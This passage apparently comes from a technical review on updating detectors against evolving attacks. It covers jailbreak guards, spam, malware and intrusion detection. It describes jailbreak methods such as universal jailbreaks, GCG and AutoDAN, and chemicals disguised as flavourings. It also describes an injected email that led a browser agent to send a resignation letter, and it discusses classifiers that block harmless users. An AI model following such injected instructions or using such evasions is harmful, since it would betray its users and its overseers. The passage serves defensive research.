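This is why generated variants allow a much lower trigger threshold. Guldemir and colleagues waited for 100 malware files so that their network wouldn't overfit to a few, whereas Peng and colleagues started from one jailbreak. But the generator has to infer which parts of that one jailbreak are essential, and it can get this wrong. In one failure that Peng and colleagues print, the generator turned a jailbreak meant to obtain bomb instructions into a request for help building a community warning device from household items. If the guard is trained to treat examples like that as attacks, it may start refusing people who want to build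 an alarm.

### Keeping refusals of harmless queries down

Training on thousands of attacks can also raise the guard's scores for harmless prompts, so Peng and colleagues reset its blocking threshold to refuse the same share of them as before. Suppose the old guard refused 60 of 6,000 harmless prompts. Engineers score the same prompts with the new guard and set the threshold just below the sixtieth-highest score. The new guard then also refuses 60, so it can catch more attacks only by ranking them higher relative to harmless prompts.

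Fine-tuning still raised refusals slightly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot queries, though less than the other four defences did. Peng and colleagues had set the threshold using prompts from the training set, which the guard had already learned to score as harmless. New harmless prompts probably score slightly higher, so more of them exceed the threshold. Calibrating on prompts kept out of training should reduce this problem. The small increase may also make the method look better than it is, because the original guard had probably never trained on WildChat. Peng and colleagues note that some of the benefit may have come from getting used to that kind of query.

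WildChat is also an easy test, since its queries had been filtered for inappropriate content. Harmless questions that resemble attacks are more likely to be wrongly blocked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test using about 16,000 prompts from people paid to attack the company's classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and expected that training on harmless advanced questions would correct this.

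That kind of damage would barely change the overall refusal rate. If one query in 1,000 is an advanced biology question, an increase of 3.6 percentage points on those questions raises the overall rate by only 0.0036 points. An operator who wants to update quickly therefore needs separate tests for the legitimate users whose queries look most like the attack.

Peng and colleagues list other conditions for a fast response to work. Somebody has to find the jailbreak soon after attackers start using it, and a single successful attack must not do serious harm. Their benchmark doesn't measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. It assumes that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after the chatbot has sent them. The researchers also fixed the unseen variants in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained guard and looked for a way around it.

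### Ten months of jailbreaks

How fast an operator needs to react depends on how fast attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. It focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are texts that work with almost any harmful request pasted into them.

The researchers collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. They reconstructed the other 3,000 from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a pool of 76. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest tricks. The researchers added a different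 harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

When a detector was trained on the first month of data and not retrained, its false negative rate rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without any more human labels. They used *self-labelling*, in which each week's version labelled the new prompts and the next version trained on those labels and all the earlier data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-labelling cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with the correct label for every prompt.

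Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector's confidence fell gradually, so it could still label most new jailbreaks correctly and be retrained on them. The dataset probably helped too, because its 3,000 prompts used only 76 jailbreaks, so each appeared about 40 times on average, with a different request each time. A detector that catches a jailbreak once has a good chance of catching it again. The result is therefore stronger evidence that self-labelling can keep up with jailbreaks as they spread than that it can catch really new ones.

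### Longer intervals and smaller models

When the detector started with a month of human labels, retraining it monthly on its own labels worked as well as retraining it weekly. In the last month of data, both versions missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the fixed detector missed 5.5%.

The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of human labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed.

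| Labels used for retraining | False positive rate | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Detector's own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Correct labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Detector's own labels | 1% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

With correct labels, waiting two months instead of a week to retrain made almost no difference. When the detector used its own labels, it did worse the longer it waited, presumably because it had to label more unfamiliar prompts before each update. In this dataset, fast retraining mainly made up for poor labels, because the attacks themselves changed too slowly to require it.

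The fixed detector missed 4.5% of attacks at the 0.3% false positive rate and 2.0% at the 1% rate. So at the 1% rate, every version of self-labelling in the table did worse than the fixed detector. Some of that gap could be chance, because Piet and colleagues ran these comparisons only once. When they repeated their main experiment ten times, the fixed detector's result was uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

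Detectors that took less compute to train also depended heavily on correct labels. These results are for a 1% false positive rate and a month of initial labels. The main detector, a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters, missed 2.0% of attacks when fixed and 0.2% when retrained weekly, whether on correct labels or its own. TinyLlama, about a third of the size, missed 6.5% when fixed, 0.3% when retrained on correct labels and 5.4% when retrained on its own. A small classifier trained on top of the frozen larger model missed 3.6% when fixed, 0.1% with correct labels and 4.4% with its own, so retraining on its own labels was worse than leaving it fixed.

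Another way to save money is to retrain only on the prompts the detector is least certain about. Keeping only the most uncertain half of each week's data raised the main detector's miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than never retraining it. The detector is also most likely to label those prompts wrongly, and the easier prompts seem to have kept it stable.

### Finding attacks the detector has never seen

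Self-labelling does not help if the detector labels a new attack as harmless. Piet and colleagues showed this with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that can break a model's safety training. Neither method appeared in the dataset. The continuously retrained detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that did.

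The researchers therefore built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation classifier checks the chatbot's answer. If the answer is harmless, the monitor stops there.
2. A language model splits the prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful request.
3. The monitor pastes ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak.

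Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, helps avoid a common false report of a universal jailbreak. A long prompt can lead the model to ignore each new request and answer the original one again. If this happens ten times, all ten answers are harmful, but the monitor counts only one type of harm.

The monitor caught 79% of the harmful GCG attacks and 51% of the harmful AutoDAN attacks. On the original dataset it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It can't start until the chatbot has answered, and running ten more requests takes too much compute for ordinary traffic, so it wasn't designed to block prompts. It is better suited to finding the first example of a new attack, which an analyst can confirm and then add to the training set or use to generate variants as Peng and colleagues did.

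A false positive rate of 1% still means 1,000 false leads in every 100,000 harmless queries. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert people and say it may not be suitable for retraining classifiers automatically.

### An attacker with fresh knowledge

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design jailbreaks to get past it. Its data came from people trying to get past the chatbots of 2023, whose developers were also improving the models' safety training. Nobody in the dataset responded to the detector's weekly updates, so the experiment measures only how well a detector follows attacks that change for other reasons.

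*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) seems to offer more hope against a determined attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy retrained three detectors every day on a random sample of all the traffic so far. They gave the attacker full knowledge of one day's detector, enough to calculate which changes to the traffic's measured features, such as packet lengths, would cause it to make mistakes. They then tested the resulting attacks on that day's detector and on the versions deployed one and two days later.

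These were some of the accuracy figures:

| Detector and attack | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, one-step attack | 99.7% | 75.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Convolutional network, repeated small steps | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine, one-step attack | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Accuracy recovered to more than 90% in every case after one retraining, although the training data contained none of the altered traffic. The detectors recovered without learning to recognise the attack, because retraining had moved the boundary between harmful and harmless traffic, and the changes the attacker had calculated for the old boundary no longer pushed intrusions across the new one.

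The accuracy figures overstate the recovery. The neural network caught every intrusion in the test before the one-step attack, 51.3% of them during it and 88.0% one day later.

Retraining would probably not stop an attacker with fresh knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy didn't calculate a new attack against each retrained version, but the same-day results show what such an attacker can do to a detector trained by the same process. Nothing in the new training data would have prepared the retrained versions for a new attack.

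Daily retraining of this kind helps only if the attacker needs more than a day to study the current version and prepare. elShehaby and Matrawy think this is realistic for intrusion detection, because outsiders can't normally see the detector's decisions. A spammer with a test mailbox, by contrast, can find out within minutes whether "ch3ap" gets through. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect that retraining wouldn't affect attackers who alter their traffic blindly, since they don't rely on knowledge of the detector that could go out of date. But blind changes are unreliable and can make an intrusion easier to detect.

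OpenAI tries to protect its Atlas browser agent from well-informed attackers by building an automated one. This attacker can test a hidden instruction on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning (which outsiders can't see), and revise the instruction several times before using it. In one demonstration, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrains the agent on the successful attacks and also uses them to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

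OpenAI made the update it described in December 2025 after its own system discovered a new class of attack. If the company finds an attack before anyone uses it, the response time in the sense used here is zero. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how long the fix took or whether the new agent refused more harmless tasks, so we can't tell what drawbacks the extra protection had.

### How quickly laboratories update

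A public test by Anthropic gives some idea of how much time a defender may have. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a week trying to get a chatbot protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak the company judged to be universal. The safeguards report estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours.

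Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test. It said that in normal use it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the system if necessary. The test also made the attackers' work easier than usual, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions.

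According to the safeguards report, Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier from generated variants and one to two hours to evaluate it. Deploying it can then take days. Adjusting the classifiers to fix a vulnerability often takes one to ten days in all. Faster training would therefore make little difference to the response time, while faster deployment could save days. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours per round is near the short end of Anthropic's range.

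Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether that is plausible depends on both the response time and how often new jailbreaks appear. If a fix takes R days and the next jailbreak appears D days after the fix, the system is exposed for a share

R / (R + D)

of the time. With a one-day fix, exposure on one day in five to ten requires four to nine days of protection between jailbreaks. With a ten-day fix, it requires 40 to 90.

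Some vulnerabilities need more than an adjustment, and Anthropic allows weeks or months to fix these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request among the functions of a computer program, or told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. One of the existing classifiers read only the model's answers. An answer about food flavourings can look innocent without the instructions that produced it, so training the classifier on more such answers would not have supplied the missing context. Anthropic's researchers replaced the two existing classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the conversation. In tests by people paid to break the system, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 to 0.9 per 100,000 queries. The final version, which added less computationally demanding screening based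 on the model's internal activity, reduced the rate to 0.5.

The final version also flagged only 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on live conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. Comparing the new system with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its earlier one therefore exaggerates the redesign's improvement. The slower response had fewer vulnerabilities and slightly fewer refusals, whereas the quick retraining described in the safeguards report had increased false positives on biology questions.

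### Blocking widely while the fix is on its way

An operator who can't wait for a precise fix can block too much at first and narrow the block later. In the spam example, the operator could hold back every message containing a word with a digit in the middle while training the new version. If this stops 200 spams a day and delays 20 legitimate emails, and each delay is as bad as a loss, the harm equals the benefit at Graham's rate. For a campaign of 2,000 spams a day, the temporary rule is clearly worthwhile, as long as the operator removes it afterwards.

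Anthropic went much further in June 2026, though not by choice. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required it to keep foreign nationals from using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to the controls in more than 99% of cases. For legitimate users, the 19-day suspension was equivalent to a classifier that blocked every request, a false positive rate of 100%. Those 19 days also included the government's decision to lift the controls, so they are a poor measure of how long the classifier took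 to build.

Fable 5 was already blocking many harmless requests before the suspension. Anthropic had launched it with a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, meaning it deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. The biology classifiers later became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic narrowed the margin so that many more harmless requests got through.

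A wide margin can catch variants that nobody has seen yet, which reduces the need for a fast response. But it also wrongly flags more legitimate users, even when there is no attack. The right width depends on how much damage a successful attack could do before the classifier is fixed.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is in cybersecurity, from 0 for one that gives attackers nothing new to 4 for a critical one. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have scored highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

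A score like this can help an operator estimate the harm from waiting, which is an input to the cost rule for triggers. The draft treats each level as several times more serious than the one below, so a level-4 jailbreak could justify a broad block or an update based on one example, while a fix for a level-1 one could wait for more evidence. The scale rates only the harm from the jailbreak, so the operator still has to estimate how many legitimate users a hurried fix would turn away.

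## What goes into the new training set

Once the operator has enough reports of "che4p" to retrain the filter, they have to decide which other messages to include in the training set. If they include only the new reports, the filter may stop blocking last month's spam. If they include every message anyone has ever reported, the training set grows with each round, and retraining takes more compute.

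The operator can train on the newest attacks only, on a sliding window of the last few rounds, on everything collected so far, or on the newest attacks plus a selected sample of older ones. Suppose 1,000 examples arrive each week, the operator retrains weekly, and each update goes through its training set once. Over a year, the four policies compare roughly like this:

| Training data | Examples processed in a year | Old attacks that may work again |
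|---|---|---|
| Newest week | 52,000 | Any that were absent that week |
| Last four weeks | 202,000 | Any that were absent for four weeks |
| Everything so far | 1,378,000 | Few |
| Newest week plus 1,000 older examples | 103,000 | Those the sample leaves out |

If each round retrains on everything collected so far, k rounds that each add n examples process n + 2n + … + kn, or nk(k + 1)/2, examples in total, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the work. A filter like Graham's avoids this because it can add new word counts to the old ones without rereading any mail. Most neural networks can't be updated this way. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, point out that the AV-TEST Institute sees about 450,000 new malware samples a day, and that retraining on the whole history quickly becomes infeasible at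 that rate.

Training on a sliding window takes less compute, but an attacker can wait for old attacks to drop out of it. Once the filter blocks "che4p", the spammer stops using it, users have nothing to report, and after four weeks a four-week window contains no examples of it. If the filter keeps nothing from outside a window of W rounds, a spammer can evade it indefinitely by rotating W + 1 spellings. With weekly rounds, that takes five spellings for a four-week window and two for a filter trained on the newest week. *MADAR* (2025) calls the malware version of this a retrograde attack, in which attackers bring back old malware, or a slightly modified copy, after updates have left the detector unable to recognise it.

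Random samples tend to miss rare attacks. If 51,000 older examples have accumulated after a year, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any given one. If an attack left only 20 examples, the sample will contain none of them about two times in three. Drawing the same number of examples from every known attack solves this, but someone first has to sort the attacks by type.

### Adding attacks instead of replacing them

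Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, show what an operator can gain by never throwing an attack away. Their algorithm, RAD, needs a model of the attacker: a procedure that takes a classifier and a malicious example and returns the altered version the attacker would send. It then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
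2. For each malicious example in that data, work out what the attacker would send against this classifier.
3. Add every altered version that isn't already in the training set, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Retrain on the enlarged set and return to step 2. Stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

Suppose the spammer will use only "cheap", "che4p", "ch3ap" and "ch34p". RAD trains on "cheap", finds that the spammer would switch to "che4p", adds that spelling, and repeats this until all four are in the training set. It stops after at most four trainings. If each new spelling replaced the last one instead, the spammer could keep going back to "cheap". RAD always stops when the number of possible alterations is finite, because every repetition must add at least one new one. When RAD stopped in the experiments, it had taken between 5 and 20 repetitions.

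Once RAD has stopped, its training loss (the total penalty for mistakes on the training set) limits how much damage the modelled attacker can do. Compare two sums for the final filter:

training loss = loss on legitimate mail + loss on the original spam + loss on all stored alterations

risk under attack = loss on legitimate mail + loss on the spam as the attacker would now send it

(Both also include the same penalty for complexity.) Because step 2 produced nothing new, whatever the attacker would now send is already in the training set. Every term in the second sum therefore appears in the first, and the extra terms in the first can't be negative. So

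training loss ≥ risk of this filter under attack ≥ lowest risk any filter could achieve under attack

Li and colleagues state the result for the last of these quantities, but their proof also covers the middle one, which is more useful to an operator. If each mistake counts as 1 and the final filter misclassifies three legitimate emails and five of the stored spams, the attacker can cause at most eight mistakes on this data. The true number may be lower, since some of those five may be old alterations that the attacker would no longer choose. If the filter makes hundreds of mistakes on its training data, the limit still holds but is of little use.

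The proof fails if the operator removes any of the stored alterations, because the attacker's best move might be one of those removed. Its loss would then be missing from the first sum. The guarantee also fails if the operator gives the alterations less weight, for instance to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the attacker. A real spammer can exceed the limit by finding a better alteration than the modeled attacker does, and for many kinds of classifier, finding the best alteration is computationally intractable. Li and colleagues therefore use an approximate search that changes one feature at a time from several random starting points, and they loosen the limit to allow for the chance that the search misses the best alteration. The limit covers only altered versions of spam in the training set, not new campaigns. Spammers can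 also invent far more than four spellings.

On the Enron email collection, RAD did nearly as well as a method that directly minimises the risk under attack. That method can handle only about 30 features, whereas RAD worked with 2,000. Retraining still helped on the same emails when the defender had misjudged how much the attacker would lose by altering them. In a separate test on unaltered images of handwritten digits, retraining never made the classifiers significantly worse.

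An operator who simply accumulates reports doesn't get the guarantee, because the buffer contains what spammers happened to send, and RAD needs the best alteration of every spam. Accumulation can still stop spammers from going back to old tricks. Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, measured the difference with a neural network that looks for malware communicating with its controllers. It uses 86 measurements of each encrypted connection, such as its duration and number of packets. In each of five rounds, they altered the malicious connections to get past the current detector and then trained the next one in three different ways. All three training sets included the original harmless traffic. By the third round, the detectors missed these shares:

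| Malicious examples in training | Original malicious traffic | First-round attacks | Third-round attacks | New attacks on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attacks | 100% | 97.6% | 0.1% | 91.7% |
| Original traffic and latest attacks | 2.9% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Original traffic and all attacks so far | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Keeping the original traffic in the training set preserved the ability to detect it, but didn't protect against first-round attacks. Accumulation did, and the next attack also rarely succeeded against it. That last result probably overstates how well accumulation works, because the attack took a single step of fixed size and a more persistent attacker might have evaded the detector. The attack could also change measurements that real malware can't easily change, for example by making a connection shorter. Accumulation temporarily raised the miss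 rate on the original traffic from 2.7% before any retraining to 8.3% in the third round, before it fell to 3.1% in the fourth.

### Forgetting

*Forgetting* is a drop in a detector's ability to catch earlier attacks after it is trained on newer ones. Ghiani and colleagues measure it as the best accuracy any earlier version achieved on an old set of examples, minus the current version's accuracy on that set. In the second row of the table, the first two detectors had caught 99.9% of first-round attacks and the third caught 14.6%, so forgetting was 85.3 percentage points.

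Operators should compare each update with the best earlier version, not just the previous one. Sangfor rejects an update that loses more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If an operator used such a rule but compared updates only with the previous version, ten updates that each lost 4 points on the same threat would all pass, and the detector would end up 40 points worse on it.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) shows how forgetting happens in a simple example. A small network learns to separate two groups of points on a plane. On each pass through the data, the training algorithm shifts every point by up to 0.1 in each direction to try to make the network misclassify it, then adjusts the boundary to classify the shifted points correctly. The boundary after pass 116 fits the points shifted during that pass, but misclassifies more of the shifted points from pass 115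 than the previous boundary did. The algorithm had discarded those older points, so nothing stopped the boundary from moving back across them.

Their remedy keeps the altered examples from the previous pass and penalises the network if its output on them differs from its output on the unaltered originals. The penalty is heavier for examples the network is still likely to get wrong. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, this raised accuracy under attack from 22.0% to 24.2%. Going back one pass worked better than going back several, but this is only weak evidence for training a deployed filter on just the last two rounds. Each training pass alters the same photographs to fool almost the same network, so the previous pass probably contains most of what older ones could add. The attacks on a deployed filter can be quite different from one round to the next.

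Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested different attacks in sequence. They trained an image classifier to resist small pixel changes with a limited total size, then introduced three more attacks in turn: StAdv, which bends the image slightly; pixel changes with a limit on each pixel; and ReColor, which shifts the colours. When they updated the classifier on the newest attack alone, its accuracy changed as follows:

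| Newest attack in training | Unaltered images | Images altered by StAdv |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 80.9% | 54.5% |
| Limited change to each pixel | 88.0% | 11.2% |
| ReColor | 90.4% | 3.9% |

An operator who tested only ordinary images would see accuracy rise by almost ten points and miss that an attack the classifier had learned to resist had begun to work again. Accuracy against the first attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after training on StAdv, but recovered to 70.5% after training on the third attack, which, like the first, makes small changes to pixels. The old attacks most likely to work again are therefore those least like the recent ones.

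### Replaying old attacks

Mixing stored attacks into the new training data is called *replay*. In Dai and colleagues' version, each batch of training images used one of the known attacks, and the algorithm more often chose attacks on which the classifier was making more mistakes. After training on all four attacks, the classifier's accuracy against StAdv was 44.8%, compared with 3.9% without replay. The share of images it classified correctly under all four attacks rose from 2.5% to 29.4%. Replay lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.4% to 86.6%. The final update with replay took 2.3 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for training on ReColor alone.

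Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, tested how much older training data a detector needs. They trained detectors on fake images from 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, adding four generators at a time in order of release. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. On generators already seen, this chance was 99.3% for their strongest network when trained on everything so far and 96.2% when trained only on the newest group. Adding a fixed store of 10,000 older images to the newest group raised the 96.2% to 98.1%. Adding instead a store that kept all of a generator's images at first, then half, then a third, and so on, raised it to 98.7%.

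On average, training with the fixed store took 30% of the computation of training on everything, and training with the shrinking shares took 43%. Training only on the newest group took 23%, so the fixed store added little computation. One smaller network, ResNet-50, forgot more. It scored 92.0% when trained on everything, 82.1% when trained only on the newest group, and 86.8% when trained with the fixed store.

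Gradually reducing the share of old examples makes sense for deepfakes, because people abandon old generators when better ones come out. Pellegrini and colleagues give this as a reason for their schedule. Spammers, however, have more reason to return to an old trick once the filter has stopped blocking it. A spam filter is therefore safer if its training set keeps a minimum number of examples of each old attack, however long ago the attack last appeared.

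Another approach is to replay an old attack only when it comes back. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) applies this to a detector that monitors optical fibres for jamming and other interference. The detector updates after every batch of 100 measurements, most of them harmless. If its accuracy on a batch falls below 90%, the system replaces harmless measurements with stored attacks until attacks make up half the batch. A batch with 15 attacks, for example, gets 35 more.

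The researchers ran six attacks one after another and then repeated the sequence. With the rebalanced batches, the detector recovered from each returning attack an average of 13.5 batches, or 1,350 measurements, sooner. Adding a second layer to the network instead brought accuracy back to 95% a further 13 batches sooner. Doing both cut recovery time by 37%, a figure the paper's abstract attributes to rebalancing alone. The method needs correct labels for each batch and a way to recognise which old attack has returned. It reacts only after the detector has started missing the attack, so it shortens the damage from forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

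Operators can also avoid forgetting by storing what they learn outside the model. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set an automated jailbreaker against a guardrail that judges prompts by a list of written rules. After each of four rounds, a language model analysed the successful jailbreaks and added more general rules. Later guardrails stopped more of the attacks from earlier rounds than earlier guardrails had, and false positives stayed low. The old rules stayed in place and the model reading them didn't change, so no training overwrote earlier defences. The result therefore supports accumulating defences, but it is little evidence of whether a retrained network would forget earlier attacks. The jailbreaker still succeeded on 55% of the harmful requests it tried against the final guardrail.

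### Continuing from the current weights or starting again

An operator who retrains a neural network must also choose whether to continue from its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or restart from those it had before it saw any attacks. Pellegrini and colleagues compared the two methods for deepfake detectors. Both methods trained on all the data collected so far. Continuing gave higher scores for all four networks they tried, by 1.5 to 6.2 points on generators already seen and 1.8 to 4.9 points on the next group to be released.

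Some of this advantage may come from more training, because the continued detector had already trained on the older images in every previous update. In a separate test, training for four passes instead of one raised scores by an average of 3.6 points. An operator who restarts could make up part of the difference by training for longer, but each update would require more compute.

Training from scratch worked better than updating an existing classifier in some of the experiments by Dai and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their best replay method got 36.0% of images right under all four attacks. Training from scratch on whichever attack was worst for each image got 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with four to eight and a half hours for each replay update. Training from scratch also beat the updated classifiers on two other image collections. Updating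 therefore suits a quick fix, and the operator can retrain from scratch occasionally when there is time. Retraining from clean data also removes the effects of any bad examples used in earlier updates.

### When an update breaks what used to work

An update that causes no forgetting on average can still let individual old attacks through again. *Regression* means that the classifier got an input right before an update and gets it wrong afterwards. Researchers call each such input a *negative flip*, and an input that goes from wrong to right a *positive flip*.

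Suppose an operator tests two candidate updates on 10,000 old messages. The first corrects 120 mistakes and introduces 20. The second corrects 300 and introduces 200. Both raise accuracy by one percentage point. If the previous version was the best so far, the measure of forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so it is also the same for both. But if the 200 new mistakes are all spam messages containing "cheap", the second update lets the spammer use that word to evade the filter again.

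Ghiani and colleagues measured regression in Android malware detectors, using three datasets and five methods designed to limit forgetting. After updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. For a company with a million known samples, 3% is 30,000 files. Old files matter because a few malware families dominate Android for years and keep producing new variants. Antivirus products also use signatures, which still match exact copies after the model changes, but a slightly modified copy can get past them.

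Regression happens because training reduces the total loss and places no special value on answers that were already right. Losing one old detection to gain two new ones counts as progress. Ghiani and colleagues counter this with *positive-congruent training*, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × Σ wᵢ × ½‖f(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖²

Here f(xᵢ) and f_old(xᵢ) are the outputs of the new and old versions on training example i, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The weight wᵢ is larger for examples that the old version got right, so the new version is penalized less for changing outputs that the old one got wrong. The penalty cut regression by up to half, while detection remained competitive in most cases. Setting λ too high would presumably make it harder to learn new attacks, since the boundary has to move to catch them.

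The penalty protects only against the return of unaltered attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler regression, in which the new version still catches the original message, but an attacker limited to changes of a set size can now evade it, which was impossible with the old version. In tests on image classifiers, models that were more robust on average than their predecessors could still be fooled on some images where the older models could not.

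Angioni and colleagues respond by training on altered images and penalising the new model for departing from the old one's output where the old one resisted the attack. This reduced both kinds of regression more than the methods they compared it with. To check for the second kind, an operator has to search for new evasions against each new version of the filter. Replaying stored spam is not enough, because spammers wrote those messages to get past older versions.

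## Updating every model, only the worst, or only their weights

Many operators run a model pool instead of a single classifier, because an attacker then has to get the same message past several models. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, using tweets about news events, some of them rumours. They simulated four attacks that reworded the tweets to mislead the detector. The most effective attack succeeded 31.9% of the time against a single detector and 19.7% of the time against five detectors working together.

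When a new attack gets past the pool, the operator can choose among four policies:

- **Retrain all:** train every model on the new attack.
- **Retrain the worst:** train only the model that does worst on a chosen test.
- **Retrain the dissenters:** train the models whose answers differ from those of the rest.
- **Reweight:** leave the models alone and change how much each vote counts.

### A vote of three filters

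Suppose three filters vote on each email. One checks the words, one the links and one the headers, which record the servers the message passed through. When the spammer switches from "cheap" to "che4p", the word filter misses 60% of the campaign's emails, and the link and header filters miss 30% each. The pool misses an email if at least two filters do.

If the filters' errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the pool's miss rate is the sum of four cases:

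- all three miss: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054
- only the word and link filters miss: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- only the word and header filters miss: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- only the link and header filters miss: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036

That comes to 34.2%. The link filter alone would miss only 30%, so the outdated word filter makes the pool worse than the link filter.

If retraining cuts the word filter's miss rate to 10%, the pool misses 13.2%. If the operator instead retrains all three filters and each then misses 10%, the pool misses only 2.8%, provided their errors are still independent. They may not be, since all three have now learned from the same reports and may have the same gaps. In the extreme case, where they miss exactly the same messages, voting makes no difference and the pool misses 10%.

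If retrained filters each miss 10% of attacks, retraining all three gives a pool miss rate of at most 10%, compared with 13.2% for retraining only the word filter. This advantage depends on how well retraining works. If a retrained filter has a miss rate of r, retraining only the word filter gives a pool miss rate of 0.09 + 0.42r, while retraining all three gives r if they always fail together. In that case, retraining only the word filter is better once r exceeds about 15.5%.

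Reweighting achieves much less in this example. If the pool flags a message only when filters holding more than half of the total weight flag it, the lowest miss rate the operator can reach is 30%, by giving one of the better filters the deciding vote. Ignoring the word filter and flagging anything that either of the others flags would lower the miss rate to 9% but block more legitimate mail. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, independently of the others, the false positive rate rises from 0.03% under majority voting to 2%.

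Suppose the spammer then responds with new links that raise the link filter's miss rate to 60% and leave the other two filters' miss rates unchanged, unless the filters always fail together.

| Update | Pool's miss rate after the update | After the spammer changes the links |
|---|---|---|
| Let the link filter decide | 30% | 60% |
| Retrain the word filter | 13.2% | 23.4% |
| Retrain all, errors independent | 2.8% | 11.8% |
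| Retrain all, filters fail together | 10% | 60% |

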